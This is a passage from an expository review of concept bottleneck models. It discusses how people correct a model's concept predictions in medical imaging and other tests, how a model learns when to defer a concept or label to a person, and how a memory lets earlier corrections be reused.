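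Other medical experiments describe a clinician but simulate the corrections. *NeRD* (2026) tests a system that writes out its reasoning about skin lesions. In its "Clinician Intervention" experiment, the corrections come from the dataset's annotations and apply only to 73 cases where both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, but the experiment could not test whether corrections can make a right diagnosis wrong, because every corrected case was already misdiagnosed.

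*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) likewise replaced only the wrong concept predictions in a test on cancer images. The AUC for diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses. The paper acknowledges that this assumes someone already knows which predictions are wrong, and leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

Lai and colleagues came closer to clinical practice in their breast ultrasound experiments. Two specialists with eight and nine years of experience judged the concepts from the images without seeing the diagnoses, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The corrections therefore reflect expert judgment, but nobody made them in response to a model's prediction. A single radiologist working quickly would probably make more mistakes than this panel.

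### Learning when to hand over a concept

If people are better than the encoder at some concepts and worse at others, a model can learn which ones to pass to them. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train each concept predictor either to give a value or to defer to a person. The label predictor can defer too. Ideally, training would minimise the sum, over all the concepts and the label, of

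[model answers and is wrong] + [model defers] × (d + [person is wrong])

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a penalty for using the person's time. Deferring is worthwhile when the person's chance of error plus d is lower than the model's chance of error. In the opening example, the encoder gets 40% of doubtful values and 2.5% of confident ones wrong, while the person gets 5% wrong. If d is 0.1, the total for deferring is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so the model should defer the doubtful values, where its chance of error is 0.40, and keep the confident ones, where it is 0.025.

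That sum is too hard to minimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues give each predictor an extra "defer" output and use a smoother loss that rewards deferring on training examples where the person's recorded answer was right. The method needs examples of people's answers, including their mistakes. With enough examples, it should learn not to rely on someone whose answers about knees are no better than chance, even if that person is good at everything else.

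The test used small everyday photographs whose concepts do not fully determine the label. The people's labels were real, but their concept answers were simulated and always right. With no penalty for deferring to a person, the system reached 98.4% accuracy, and the model supplied 82% of the labels itself. Accuracy was 91.9% when the system could defer only labels and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts. With a penalty of 0.5, the system rarely deferred, and accuracy fell to 82.9%.

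The results on birds are less encouraging for concept corrections. The simulated person always knew the species but could be wrong about concepts, based on how unsure the original annotators had been. When the penalty for deferring was low, species accuracy was almost perfect because the model deferred nearly every species decision to this person. At higher penalties, letting the model defer concepts as well as labels did not significantly change accuracy. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%.

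The loss also weights every concept mistake equally, whether or not it would change the label, so the model may ask a person about concepts that don't affect the result. Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert and penalise asking for a concept as much as asking for a final diagnosis. In practice, different people can answer different questions. Chauhan and colleagues note that a non-expert can spot a fracture or a support device on a chest x-ray, while some other concepts need a radiologist.

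### Reusing earlier corrections

A correction normally affects one image, so a person may have to fix the same mistake many times. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory to a finished model:

1. When someone corrects an image, the memory stores the correction with the encoder's internal representation of that image.
2. For each new image, the model finds the most similar stored representation.
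3. If the two are close enough, the model applies the stored correction before predicting the label. Otherwise, it predicts as usual.

The builders choose the largest distance at which reused corrections do not lower accuracy. In each test below, the memory held simulated corrections. The table shows the percentage of labels each model got right, including a model fine-tuned on the same corrected images for comparison.

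| Test | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Odd or even digits, few 9s in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Odd or even digits, misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

On the bird photographs for which the model reused a correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. The overall gain was small because these were only about 5% of the photographs. The test was favourable to the method, because the memory held corrections to the original photographs and the new images were copies of them that had been blurred, recoloured or altered in other ways. The digit tests are better evidence that corrections can work on different images, although fine-tuning worked much better when the colours were misleading.

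The memory can also help people decide which images to check by flagging those that resemble past mistakes. When an oracle corrected only the flagged bird photographs, the model gained 75.5% of the greatest possible improvement. Flagging the photographs with the least certain label predictions gained 70.1%, and choosing photographs at random gained 34.3%.

Steinmann and colleagues assume the stored corrections are right. With real users, one mistaken correction could spoil the predictions for every similar image that follows. Users can at least inspect the memory and delete a bad entry, whereas a mistaken correction is much harder to undo once a model has been fine-tuned on it.
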